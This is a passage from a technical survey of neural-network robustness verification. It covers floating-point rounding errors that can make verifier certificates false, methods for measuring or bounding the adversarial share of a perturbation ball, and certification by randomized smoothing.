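3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 to small patches of that image, keeping each change that lowers the margin computed by the program.

They tried this on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For each network they used 32 test images and five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. They found an adversarial image in 82 of the 320 cases:

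| How PyTorch computes convolutions | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. The overall rate of about 26% applies to images deliberately moved to the edge of what the verifier can certify, so it does not estimate how often a certificate for an unmodified test image is false.

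Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, the incomplete verifier based on linear bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for their narrow margins. Loose bounds do not prevent false certification of a network designed to exploit rounding. CROWN merges some layers before computing its bounds, so its arithmetic differs from the program's. Jia and Rinard built a network in which this difference determines the label, and after CROWN had certified the network, they found adversarial inputs for all five implementations.

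### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier itself rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce.

The usual way to achieve theoretical soundness is interval analysis with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee practical soundness. The three-number sum shows why:

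| How the verifier computes the sum | Interval | Contains the program's result, 0? |
|---|---|---|
| float32, large numbers first | [1, 1] | no |
| float64, any order | [1, 1] | no |
| float32, left to right like the program | [0, 2] | yes |

All three intervals contain the true value, 1. In the last row, the first addition gives the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, the two float32 numbers on either side of the true sum. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves [0, 2].

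Szász and colleagues then built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, so a network can behave well under the verifier's assumptions but badly once deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness.

PyRAT, one of the competition tools, has an outward-rounding mode, which *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes as sound with respect to real arithmetic (theoretical soundness). The mode runs on CPUs but not GPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. Other leading tools do not account for rounding even in their own calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA and nnenum among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout.

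### How likely a false certificate is in an ordinary network

Murray looked for false certificates from a verifier by Tobler and colleagues. The verifier avoids rounding errors by using exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but it assumes that the network also computes exactly. It multiplies the radius by a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change, and certifies an input if its margin is larger than the product.

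The first search allowed any float32 input and any radius. It found false certificates for all three networks tested, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. For the same networks in float16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

The second search used the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, and only ordinary images with 256 brightness levels. It found no false certificates among the test images. The search was not exhaustive, but the result is plausible because most test images had margins well above the required minimum and the rounding errors were tiny.

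Murray then altered each network by adding large numbers that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors, as in the three-number sum. The verifier's certificates stayed almost the same, and test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. This time the second search found false certificates for 24 MNIST images (0.25% of those certified), 204 Fashion MNIST images (2.5%) and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9%).

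Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a certificate at a standard radius if a trusted party trained the network. The risk is greater when an untrusted party supplies the network and the user accepts it because of the certificate.

### Rounding outward for every order

Outward rounding can be extended to cover the rounding errors of the program that runs the network as well as the verifier's own. GPUPoly, a verifier that computes linear bounds on GPUs, stores each coefficient of a bound as an interval and widens every term of a sum to allow for other orders of addition. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), this doubles the memory needed, more than doubles the number of operations and rules out standard linear-algebra libraries.

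Allowing for rounding error can also eliminate most of the certificates. Murray ran GPUPoly's float32 mode on five image classifiers, and on four of them it certified almost nothing, because the allowances for rounding grow from layer to layer until they exceed the margins.

### Requiring a larger margin

A verifier can instead reason in real arithmetic and require a margin larger than the rounding error. Let ĝ(δ) be the margin the program computes, and suppose it differs from g(δ) by at most E everywhere on the ball. If the verifier proves that g is at least L on the ball, then ĝ is at least L − E there. The program is therefore robust if L > E, whereas the real-arithmetic proof needs only L > 0.

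E has to come from an analysis of the network. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a small threshold, or proving robustness at radius 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999. Scaling up a network's scores also scales up the rounding errors, which can then exceed any fixed threshold.

Murray derives E from the weights. A float32 operation normally has a relative error of at most u = 2^−24. For a sum of n products, the error is at most

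((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

apart from a negligible term for extremely small numbers. This holds for every order of addition. For the three-number sum the limit is about 6, while the actual error was 1. The analysis carries such limits through the network, adding each layer's new error to the amplified error from the layers before, and also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

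The resulting test certifies x if, for every competing label,

ĝ(0) − Kε − E₀ − E > 0.

Here ĝ(0) is the computed margin over that label at x, and K is the Lipschitz constant. E₀ bounds the rounding error at x, and E bounds it at every other input in the ball. The test rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

The table compares certified accuracy with and without an allowance for float32 rounding. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

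| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The last column comes from a modified GPUPoly that allows for less rounding error than a sound float32 verifier should, so it makes the tool look better than it is. GPUPoly also only had to certify an ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which is easier than certifying the whole ℓ2 ball.

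CIFAR-10 loses the most in Murray's test because its inputs are large compared with the radius, and the rounding allowance grows with input size. On this network the allowance is on average slightly larger than Kε. Measuring the actual rounding error at each test image, by also running the network in float64, raises certified accuracy from 16.96% to 27.52%.

The test takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per image on a laptop, or up to 16 with these measurements. It covers fully connected ReLU networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, and it certifies nothing in float16. It also assumes that the program rounds each operation separately, which may not be true of GPU methods that combine operations.

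### Changing the arithmetic or verifying the program

A quantized network restricts its weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, so that a processor can compute with integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the numbers fit the format, and the order of the additions does not affect the result. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode this integer arithmetic bit by bit as a mixed-integer program in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. The resulting certificate applies only to the quantized network, which may be less accurate than the original.

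Exact fractions would also remove rounding, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use them. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact computation. A less drastic option is to fix the order of operations so that every machine gives the same result, but *TAO* says this slows computation and takes a lot of engineering work.

The most direct remedy is to translate the network into an ordinary program and verify that program, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375 in its best configuration, but only 76 of those were proofs that a property holds. It also reported 69 violations that did not exist. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in two of its three configurations, but it solved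 at most 162 tasks and usually ran out of time or memory on the rest. The largest network in the benchmark had 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network Murray certified.

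## How much of the ball is adversarial

If A is not empty, a verifier reports one counterexample and stops, whether A fills a third of the ball or only a sliver at one corner. A's share of B, which is the volume of A divided by the volume of B, distinguishes these cases. It equals the probability that a perturbation drawn uniformly at random from B is adversarial.

### The area of A in the two-unit network

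For the two-unit ReLU network, with margin g(δ) = 1 − ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂) − ReLU(δ₁ − δ₂), the ball at ℓ∞ radius 1 is a square of area 4. A has the same three pieces as at radius 0.75, but larger:

- Where both units are on, A is the trapezoid with 1/2 ≤ δ₁ ≤ 1 and −δ₁ ≤ δ₂ ≤ δ₁. Its area is 1² − (1/2)² = 0.75.
- Where only the first unit is on, A is the triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which has area 0.25.
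- Where only the second unit is on, A is the reflection of that triangle, also with area 0.25.

The adversarial area totals 1.25, or 31.25% of the square. For any radius ε of at least 1/2, the same calculation gives ε² − 1/4 + (2ε − 1)²/2.

| ℓ∞ radius ε | Area of A | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 9.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.4375 | 19.4% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 31.25% |

At radius 0.5 the share is zero even though A contains the whole right-hand edge of the square, so a share of zero does not prove robustness. A's share of the ball can also fall as the radius grows, although its area never does. If A were one small region already inside the ball, enlarging the ball would add only safe perturbations, reducing A's share.

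### Counting by splitting

Adding up the pieces requires listing the activation patterns, and most networks have too many to list. Marzari and colleagues study the general problem of counting the inputs that violate a property, which they call #DNN-Verification. They assume the inputs lie on a finite grid, such as numbers with two decimals. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of permitted inputs, so for a norm ball it is the fraction of the ball's grid points that lie in A.

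The exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains an input that is not one. It skips boxes with no violations, counts every input in boxes with only violations, and cuts mixed boxes in half to check again. On the toy network whose output should never be negative, it counts 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%.

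For the two-unit network at radius 1, the procedure's lower and upper bounds both converge to 31.25%. The table excludes boxes that touch A only along an edge or at a corner.

| Side of each box | Mixed boxes | Bounds on the share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% to 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 28.1% to 34.4% |
| 0.125 | 8 | 29.7% to 32.8% |

Halving the side of each box halves the gap but doubles the number of mixed boxes, because the slanted edges of A never line up with the boxes. With d input coordinates, each halving can multiply the number of mixed boxes along a slanted boundary by about 2^(d−1), which is 16 for five inputs.

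The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Marzari and colleagues state that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. They use the reduction from 3-SAT by Katz and colleagues and argue that each satisfying assignment matches one violation. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in that reduction, which also affects this argument. However, their own construction gives one member of A per solution, so counting the members of A is still at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. In their later work on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues add that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP.

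In the experiments, exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

### A randomized count

Marzari and colleagues therefore propose a randomized method, CountingProVe, which searches only one branch of the tree:

1. Draw some violations from the current box and find their median along one coordinate.
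2. Cut the box there, so that each side holds about half of the violations, and keep one side at random.
3. Repeat until the box is small enough for an exact count.
4. After s cuts, multiply that count by 2^s to estimate the total, then by 2^(−β) as a safety margin.

A violation remains after each cut with probability 1/2, however uneven the cut is, so the expected estimate is exactly 2^(−β) times the true number. By Markov's inequality, each run therefore overestimates the true number with probability at most 2^(−β). The algorithm runs t times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if every run was too high. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this happens with probability at most 2^(−7), or 0.8%. Poor cuts make the lower bound looser but not invalid. Running the method on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

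For one network with five inputs, CountingProVe bounded the violation rate between 8.42% and 13.2% in about two hours. Marzari and colleagues also ran it on the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex tests. They checked the property that "clear of conflict" should never have the highest score when a distant intruder flies much more slowly than the user's own aircraft. This property fails for some inputs in 34 of the 45 networks. For one of them, network 2.1, the method took 246 minutes to bound the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%.

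Plain sampling does better here. In the later paper, Marzari and colleagues drew a million random inputs for the same network and property in 0.6 seconds, and 0.75% of them were violations. The statistical error of that estimate is about 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence. CountingProVe's guarantee is also probabilistic, so it offers little advantage when violations are common enough for sampling to find them.

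### Regions that are probably safe

The later method, ε-ProVe, returns a list of boxes that shows where the safe inputs are, which a single percentage cannot do. Here ε is the smallest box side the method will use, not a radius. The method draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. It reports the box as safe if all of them are safe, and as unsafe if all of them are violations. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and continues.

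The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by Wilks. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box is unsafe, the chance that n independent draws from it are all safe is below R^n. Marzari and colleagues choose R = 99.5% and draw 3,500 inputs per box. For up to about 10,000 boxes, this gives 99.9% confidence that every box reported as safe is at least 99.5% safe.

| Network | Boxes reported safe | Share of inputs in them | Safe share by another method | Time for ε-ProVe |
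|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1%, exact count | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59%, sampling | 60.6 s |
| Collision avoidance 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25%, sampling | 26.9 s |

For two other networks, ε-ProVe reported the whole domain as safe, and a conventional verifier confirmed this.

A box reported as safe can contain violations, so it is not guaranteed to be an inner approximation of S. In the two-unit network at radius 0.5001, A is a thin strip along the right-hand edge that covers 0.01% of the square. About 70% of the time, all 3,500 uniform draws miss the strip, and ε-ProVe reports the entire square as safe. The report satisfies the guarantee because 0.01% is less than the allowed 0.5%, but a gradient attack from the right starting point would reach the strip in a few steps.

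A second guarantee concerns how much of the safe set ε-ProVe finds, and it weakens quickly as the dimension d grows. If S can be divided into boxes whose sides are at least k times the smallest side ε-ProVe will use, the theorem guarantees that ε-ProVe finds at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of the volume of S. For k = 100, this fraction is 96% with two inputs, but only about 10^(−7) with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

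### Polytopes inside and around the safe set

Given a linear lower bound h(δ) on the margin, every perturbation in the ball with h(δ) > 0 is safe, so these perturbations form a polytope inside the safe set S. Given a linear upper bound k(δ), every safe perturbation satisfies k(δ) > 0, so the perturbations in the ball that meet this condition form a polytope containing S.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method for approximating a preimage, the set of inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs. If those outputs are the ones where label y wins, the preimage within the ball is S shifted by x. Zhang and colleagues count ties as correct. A single pair of polytopes usually fits poorly, so PREMAP splits the ball and computes new bounds on each part, producing a collection of polytopes that do not overlap.

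In the two-unit network at ℓ∞ radius 1, S covers 68.75% of the square. The linear lower bound on the whole square is h(δ) = −1 − δ₁, which is never positive there, so the inner polytope is empty. Splitting helps:

| Split | Share of the square proved safe |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The square, at δ₁ = 0 | 25% |
| The first unit, on or off | 33.3% |
| Both units, on or off | 68.75%, all of S |

PREMAP splits in the same way as a branch-and-bound robustness verifier, but it looks for the split that adds the most volume rather than the one that most improves the bound at the worst point. It also tunes the slopes α of its linear bounds to increase the volume. Random samples guide these choices, but the polytopes are valid whichever samples it draws.

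An earlier version by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, concentrated on inner polytopes. The 2024 version adds a full method for outer ones and uses the conditions from each ReLU split to tighten the bounds, much as β-CROWN does. The second change made a large difference on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 100 units. The goal was to cover 75% of the correctly classified part of an ℓ∞ ball around one image:

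| ℓ∞ radius | Coverage without the change | Coverage with it | Polytopes with it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 s |
| 0.07 | 75.2% | 75.6% | 40 | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 290 | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 16.5% | 75.1% | 563 | 366 s |

The work grows quickly with the radius because the ball's volume does. Increasing the radius from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of a 784-dimensional ℓ∞ ball by (7/6)^784, or about 10^52.

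For a network that uses two input variables to assign a vehicle to one of four parking areas, an exact method took 3,175 seconds on average and produced 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the exact set with four polytopes in about one second. With so few variables, a program can also compute and add up the polytopes' volumes to prove a bound on the share of inputs they cover. For example, Zhang and colleagues verified in 5.6 seconds that an aircraft-advice network gives the right advice on at least 90% of the inputs in a given scenario.

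They also compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN on an MNIST ball of radius 0.04. α,β-CROWN reached no decision within its 300-second limit. In three seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that covered 100% of the ball. This figure is estimated from random samples, as in the table above. The polytopes are certainly safe, but the samples could have missed a small part of the ball outside them, so A may not be empty.

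### Regions proved adversarial

The same kind of bound can prove that a region lies wholly in A. In the two-unit network, ReLU(z) is never less than z, so

g(δ) ≤ 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂) − (δ₁ − δ₂) = 1 − 2δ₁.

Every perturbation with δ₁ ≥ 1/2 is therefore adversarial. At radius 1 these form a rectangle of area 1, which is 80% of A.

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, search for such regions in image classifiers. They define a provably robust adversarial example as a large connected region of inputs that a verifier has proved to contain only adversarial examples. Their method, PARADE, works as follows:

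1. Attack an image many times and draw a box around the adversarial examples found for one wrong label.
2. Ask a verifier based on linear bounds to prove that the whole box receives that wrong label.
3. If the proof fails, use the verifier's linear bound to choose a smaller box, keeping the sum of its side lengths as large as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a proof succeeds.

PARADE can shrink each side of the box by a different amount. Moving every side inwards equally would also narrow the ranges of pixels that cause no difficulty. Shrinking the box until the current bound proves all of it would remove more volume than necessary, because the bound becomes tighter on a smaller box. PARADE therefore allows a small violation of the bound at first and reduces it over the iterations.

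Dimitrov and colleagues tested both approaches on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each attempt used one image and one wrong label that the attack could produce. An attempt succeeded if it found a proved region containing more than 1,000 adversarial images.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius of the attack | Equal shrinking: successes | Median size | PARADE: successes | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
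| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 units | 0.045 | 41 of 53 | 10^24 | 53 of 53 | 10^121 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 15 of 29 | 10^9 | 28 of 29 | 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 26 of 36 | 10^380 | 36 of 36 | 10^573 |

Even numbers this large are a poor measure of A's share of the ball. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image could take just three levels, the ball would contain about 10^1466 images, and a region with 10^573 of them would be a negligible part of it.

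The proofs also expose a weakness in an older test based on sampling. Athalye and colleagues looked for regions in which a high proportion of random samples is adversarial. Dimitrov and colleagues applied this method to combinations of rotation, scaling and shearing on MNIST, requiring at least 90% of samples to be adversarial. They found 24 regions, with an average of 95.5%. They then examined the corner of each region nearest the original image, using a smaller region with sides one tenth as long. In 14 of the 24 corners fewer than half of the samples were adversarial, and in 9 none were. The average did not show these large safe areas where the perturbation was smallest.

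PARADE works only on networks that its verifier can handle. The largest network in these tests had about 62,000 units, and Dimitrov and colleagues say the certification methods available to them cannot handle ImageNet.

### How small a share sampling can rule out

If A makes up a share q of the ball, the probability that n uniform draws from the ball all miss A is (1 − q)^n. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If every draw misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on q is therefore about 3/n. After a thousand draws without a hit, the share is probably below 0.3%, and after a million it is probably below 0.0003%.

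No number of draws brings this bound to zero, and in high dimensions the share can be far smaller than any bound of this kind. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a flat decision boundary at distance m from the input and an ℓ2 ball of radius ε ≥ m. The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap, and they prove that its share is at most

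½ (1 − (m/ε)²)^(d/2).

To see why, let P be the boundary point nearest to the input, and consider a perturbation in the cap whose component towards the boundary is t ≥ m. Its other components have a squared length of at most ε² − t², so its squared distance from P is at most (t − m)² + ε² − t² = ε² + m² − 2tm, which is no more than ε² − m² because t ≥ m. The cap therefore fits inside half a ball of radius √(ε² − m²) around P, and comparing the volumes gives the formula.

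For a boundary at half the radius, the limit falls as follows:

| Number of inputs d | Upper limit on the share of A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 11.9% |
| 100 | 3 × 10^(−7) |
| 784 (MNIST) | 5 × 10^(−50) |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 6 × 10^(−193) |

In 3,072 dimensions, the adversarial share of the ball is below 10^(−192), even though the ball's radius is twice the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation. A random perturbation spreads its length over all the coordinates, so its component in any one direction is typically only ε/√d. To have a reasonable chance of crossing the boundary, it would have to be about √3072 ≈ 55 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation.

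The share of an ℓ∞ ball taken up by the adversarial set A depends on how the classifier weights its inputs. Consider a linear margin whose safe radius is half of ε. If all d weights are equal, Hoeffding's inequality limits the share to at most e^(−d/8), or about 10^(−167) for 3,072 inputs. If the margin depends on a single pixel, the share is 1/4, because a quarter of the possible changes to that pixel are adversarial. A test on random perturbations would therefore fail only the second classifier, although both have the same safe radius.

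### Random and adversarial perturbations of real images

Sutton and colleagues compared adversarial attacks with random perturbations on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate convolutional network for each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They attacked each image with a gradient method and recorded the ℓ2 norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation found. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii 2, 5 and 10 times that norm, and counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its predicted label.

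The table gives results for test images. The figures for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST are medians over pairs of neighbouring classes. The ImageNet networks are standard pre-trained classifiers with all 1,000 classes, tested only at the largest radius.

| Dataset and network | Attack succeeded | Noise at 2 times the norm | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
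| Fashion MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns count only images on which the attack had succeeded. For each CIFAR-10 image counted, the ball was therefore known to contain an adversarial perturbation at half its radius, but 2,000 random draws from the ball included an adversarial perturbation for fewer than 2 images in 1,000. A tester who relied on these draws would have judged nearly every vulnerable image to be robust.

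The flat-boundary formula predicts even fewer hits than this. At 10 times the norm, it gives at most about a 0.02% chance that any of 2,000 draws succeeds, but the networks failed on 40.57% of the images. Real decision boundaries are curved, and some may bend around the image so that noise can cross them in many directions. The attack may also have missed the smallest perturbation, in which case the boundary was closer than the experiment assumed. The formula explains why random testing fails in high dimensions, but it does not reliably estimate the share of A in a trained network.

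Sutton and colleagues found that adding random noise during training, even in large amounts, barely reduced the success of attacks on CIFAR-10 and considerably lowered accuracy.

### The spherical-cap model

A perturbation can be adversarial without following the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance m, a perturbation of length ε at an angle θ to that route moves ε cos θ towards the boundary, so it is adversarial exactly when cos θ ≥ m/ε. On the surface of the ball, these perturbations form a spherical cap. If m is half of ε, any perturbation of length ε within 60 degrees of the shortest route is adversarial, but in 3,072 dimensions a random direction is typically about 89 degrees away from it.

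Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, use a cap model of this kind to explain a defence that relies on randomness. The defence adds noise to an incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and then classifies the result. Yuezhang and Wei found that on CIFAR-10 this moves attacked images further from the originals, although the defence's proponents had suggested it moves them closer. With one standard sampling method, the average ℓ2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64.

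The random numbers inside the diffusion model strongly affect its output. When the model processed the same input with different random numbers, the changes it made had an average correlation of only 0.22. When it processed slightly different inputs with the same random numbers, the correlation was 0.93. A gradient computed under one set of random numbers therefore gives an attacker a poor direction under another. Yuezhang and Wei report that the cosine between the attack used and the best attack determines how much of the measured robustness comes from randomness, as the cap model predicts.

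This part of the robustness can be large. The defence's original evaluation gave 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Later evaluations with better gradients gave about 46%, and Liu and colleagues measured 16.8% after removing the effect of the randomness. Researchers still disagree about whether an evaluation should let the attacker know the random numbers, but either way, much of the original figure arose because perturbations in A were hard to find, rather than because there were none.

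### Tolerating a small adversarial set

A classifier is probabilistically robust at x if A makes up at most a set share of the ball, such as 0.1%. The perturbations can follow any distribution, not only a uniform one. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a weaker notion of robustness, which other researchers usually check by sampling.

The argument for measuring how much of the ball is adversarial is strongest when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with sensor noise, dust on a lens or small changes in lighting. An engineer may reasonably want to know how often these cause an error, which worst-case verification does not measure. Worst-case verification also cannot rank two networks that both have a counterexample, even if one fails on 0.01% of the inputs and the other on half of them. The uses Marzari and colleagues give for a violation rate include selecting a model, training a network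 to reduce the rate and blocking inputs known to be unsafe.

The usefulness of this figure depends on the distribution used to compute it. A uniform draw from a high-dimensional ball is almost always close to the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the probability that the draw's norm is below 99% of the radius is about 4 × 10^(−14). The share of A therefore gives almost no information about smaller perturbations. Real disturbances are also not uniform. Blur or a change of lighting affects neighbouring pixels together, and A may be much more common among perturbations of that kind.

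A small adversarial share of the ball can also produce frequent errors if the classifier runs often. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If each frame independently had a one-in-a-million chance of an adversarial perturbation, the chance of at least one error in an hour would be about 10%.

A tolerance limits the probability of drawing a member of A at random, so it does not protect against an attacker who computes one. Sutton and colleagues describe classifiers that are both probabilistically stable and deterministically unstable, which they call dangerous for critical applications because random tests do not reveal the instability. For the CIFAR-10 networks, almost every vulnerable image passed 2,000 random trials at twice the attack's norm, even though every one had a known adversarial perturbation in the ball.

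Lowering the tolerance does not remove this objection in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the flat boundary at half the radius would pass even with a tolerance of 10^(−100), which is too small to test a network against with any feasible number of draws. Random noise can give a worst-case guarantee only if it is part of the classifier, as in randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

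## Randomized smoothing and the worst adversarial set consistent with the samples

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of the input.

The smoothed classifier has its own adversarial set A, which contains every δ in the ball for which y is not the single most probable label at x+δ. Computing A exactly would require the base classifier's decisions over a huge region. Smoothing can use one number, the probability p that the base classifier gives label y to a noisy copy of x, to prove that A is empty. (Here p is a probability, not a norm.) The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it also applies to networks too large for deterministic bounds.

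Lecuyer and colleagues first used smoothing as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then derived the largest ℓ2 radius that can be proved from p alone.

### The worst error set is a half-space

Let W be the set of inputs to which the base classifier does not give label y. Noise centred on x lands in W with probability 1 − p, but we don't know where W lies. If an attacker moves the centre to x+δ, the noise lands in W with some other probability. The smoothed classifier still returns y as long as that probability is below one half, so we need the W for which it rises the most:

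1. At any point z, divide the density of the noise centred on x+δ by the density of the noise centred on x. The ratio is exp(δ·(z−x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)), which grows as z moves further from x in the direction of δ.
2. Among all sets with mass 1 − p before the move, the one with the most mass afterwards consists of the points with the highest ratios. Any other set could gain by exchanging low-ratio points for high-ratio ones. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.
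3. The points with the highest ratios form a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For the half-space to have mass 1 − p, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. Moving the centre a distance r towards the boundary raises the mass to Φ(r/σ − Φ⁻¹(p)).

This mass is below one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). A is therefore empty at every ℓ2 radius below

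R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.163. The worst case develops as follows:

| Distance moved | Highest possible probability of landing in W |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 37.2% |
| 1.163 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% |

Brau and colleagues describe the same result as a Lipschitz condition. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Here it starts at 2.326 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it can't reach zero before distance 1.163.

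With more than two labels, the errors may fall on several of them. If no other label has probability above q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, this gives 0.274, while the two-class formula gives 0.127. Most certifiers use the two-class formula anyway, because it requires estimating only one probability.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius R is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p and q whose smoothed version changes its label. If the base classifier is linear with two labels, R equals the distance to its decision boundary. For the linear margin 1 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ from the first section, σ = 0.5 gives p = 0.814 and R = 0.447, which is the true ℓ2 safe radius.

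### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count, using the Clopper–Pearson method. If the bound exceeds one half, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise abstain.

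A failure probability of 0.001 means the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Its certificates are therefore weaker than deterministic proofs, since an average of up to 10 in every 10,000 could be false.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.14 rather than 1.163. If 990 of 1,000 agree, it is about 0.99.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. When all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 that is 0.99993, so the radius is at most about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier gives the same label to every possible input. The limit is about 3.2σ for 10,000 samples and 4.35σ for a million. More noise raises the limit but also makes images harder to recognize.

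### Certified accuracy and its cost

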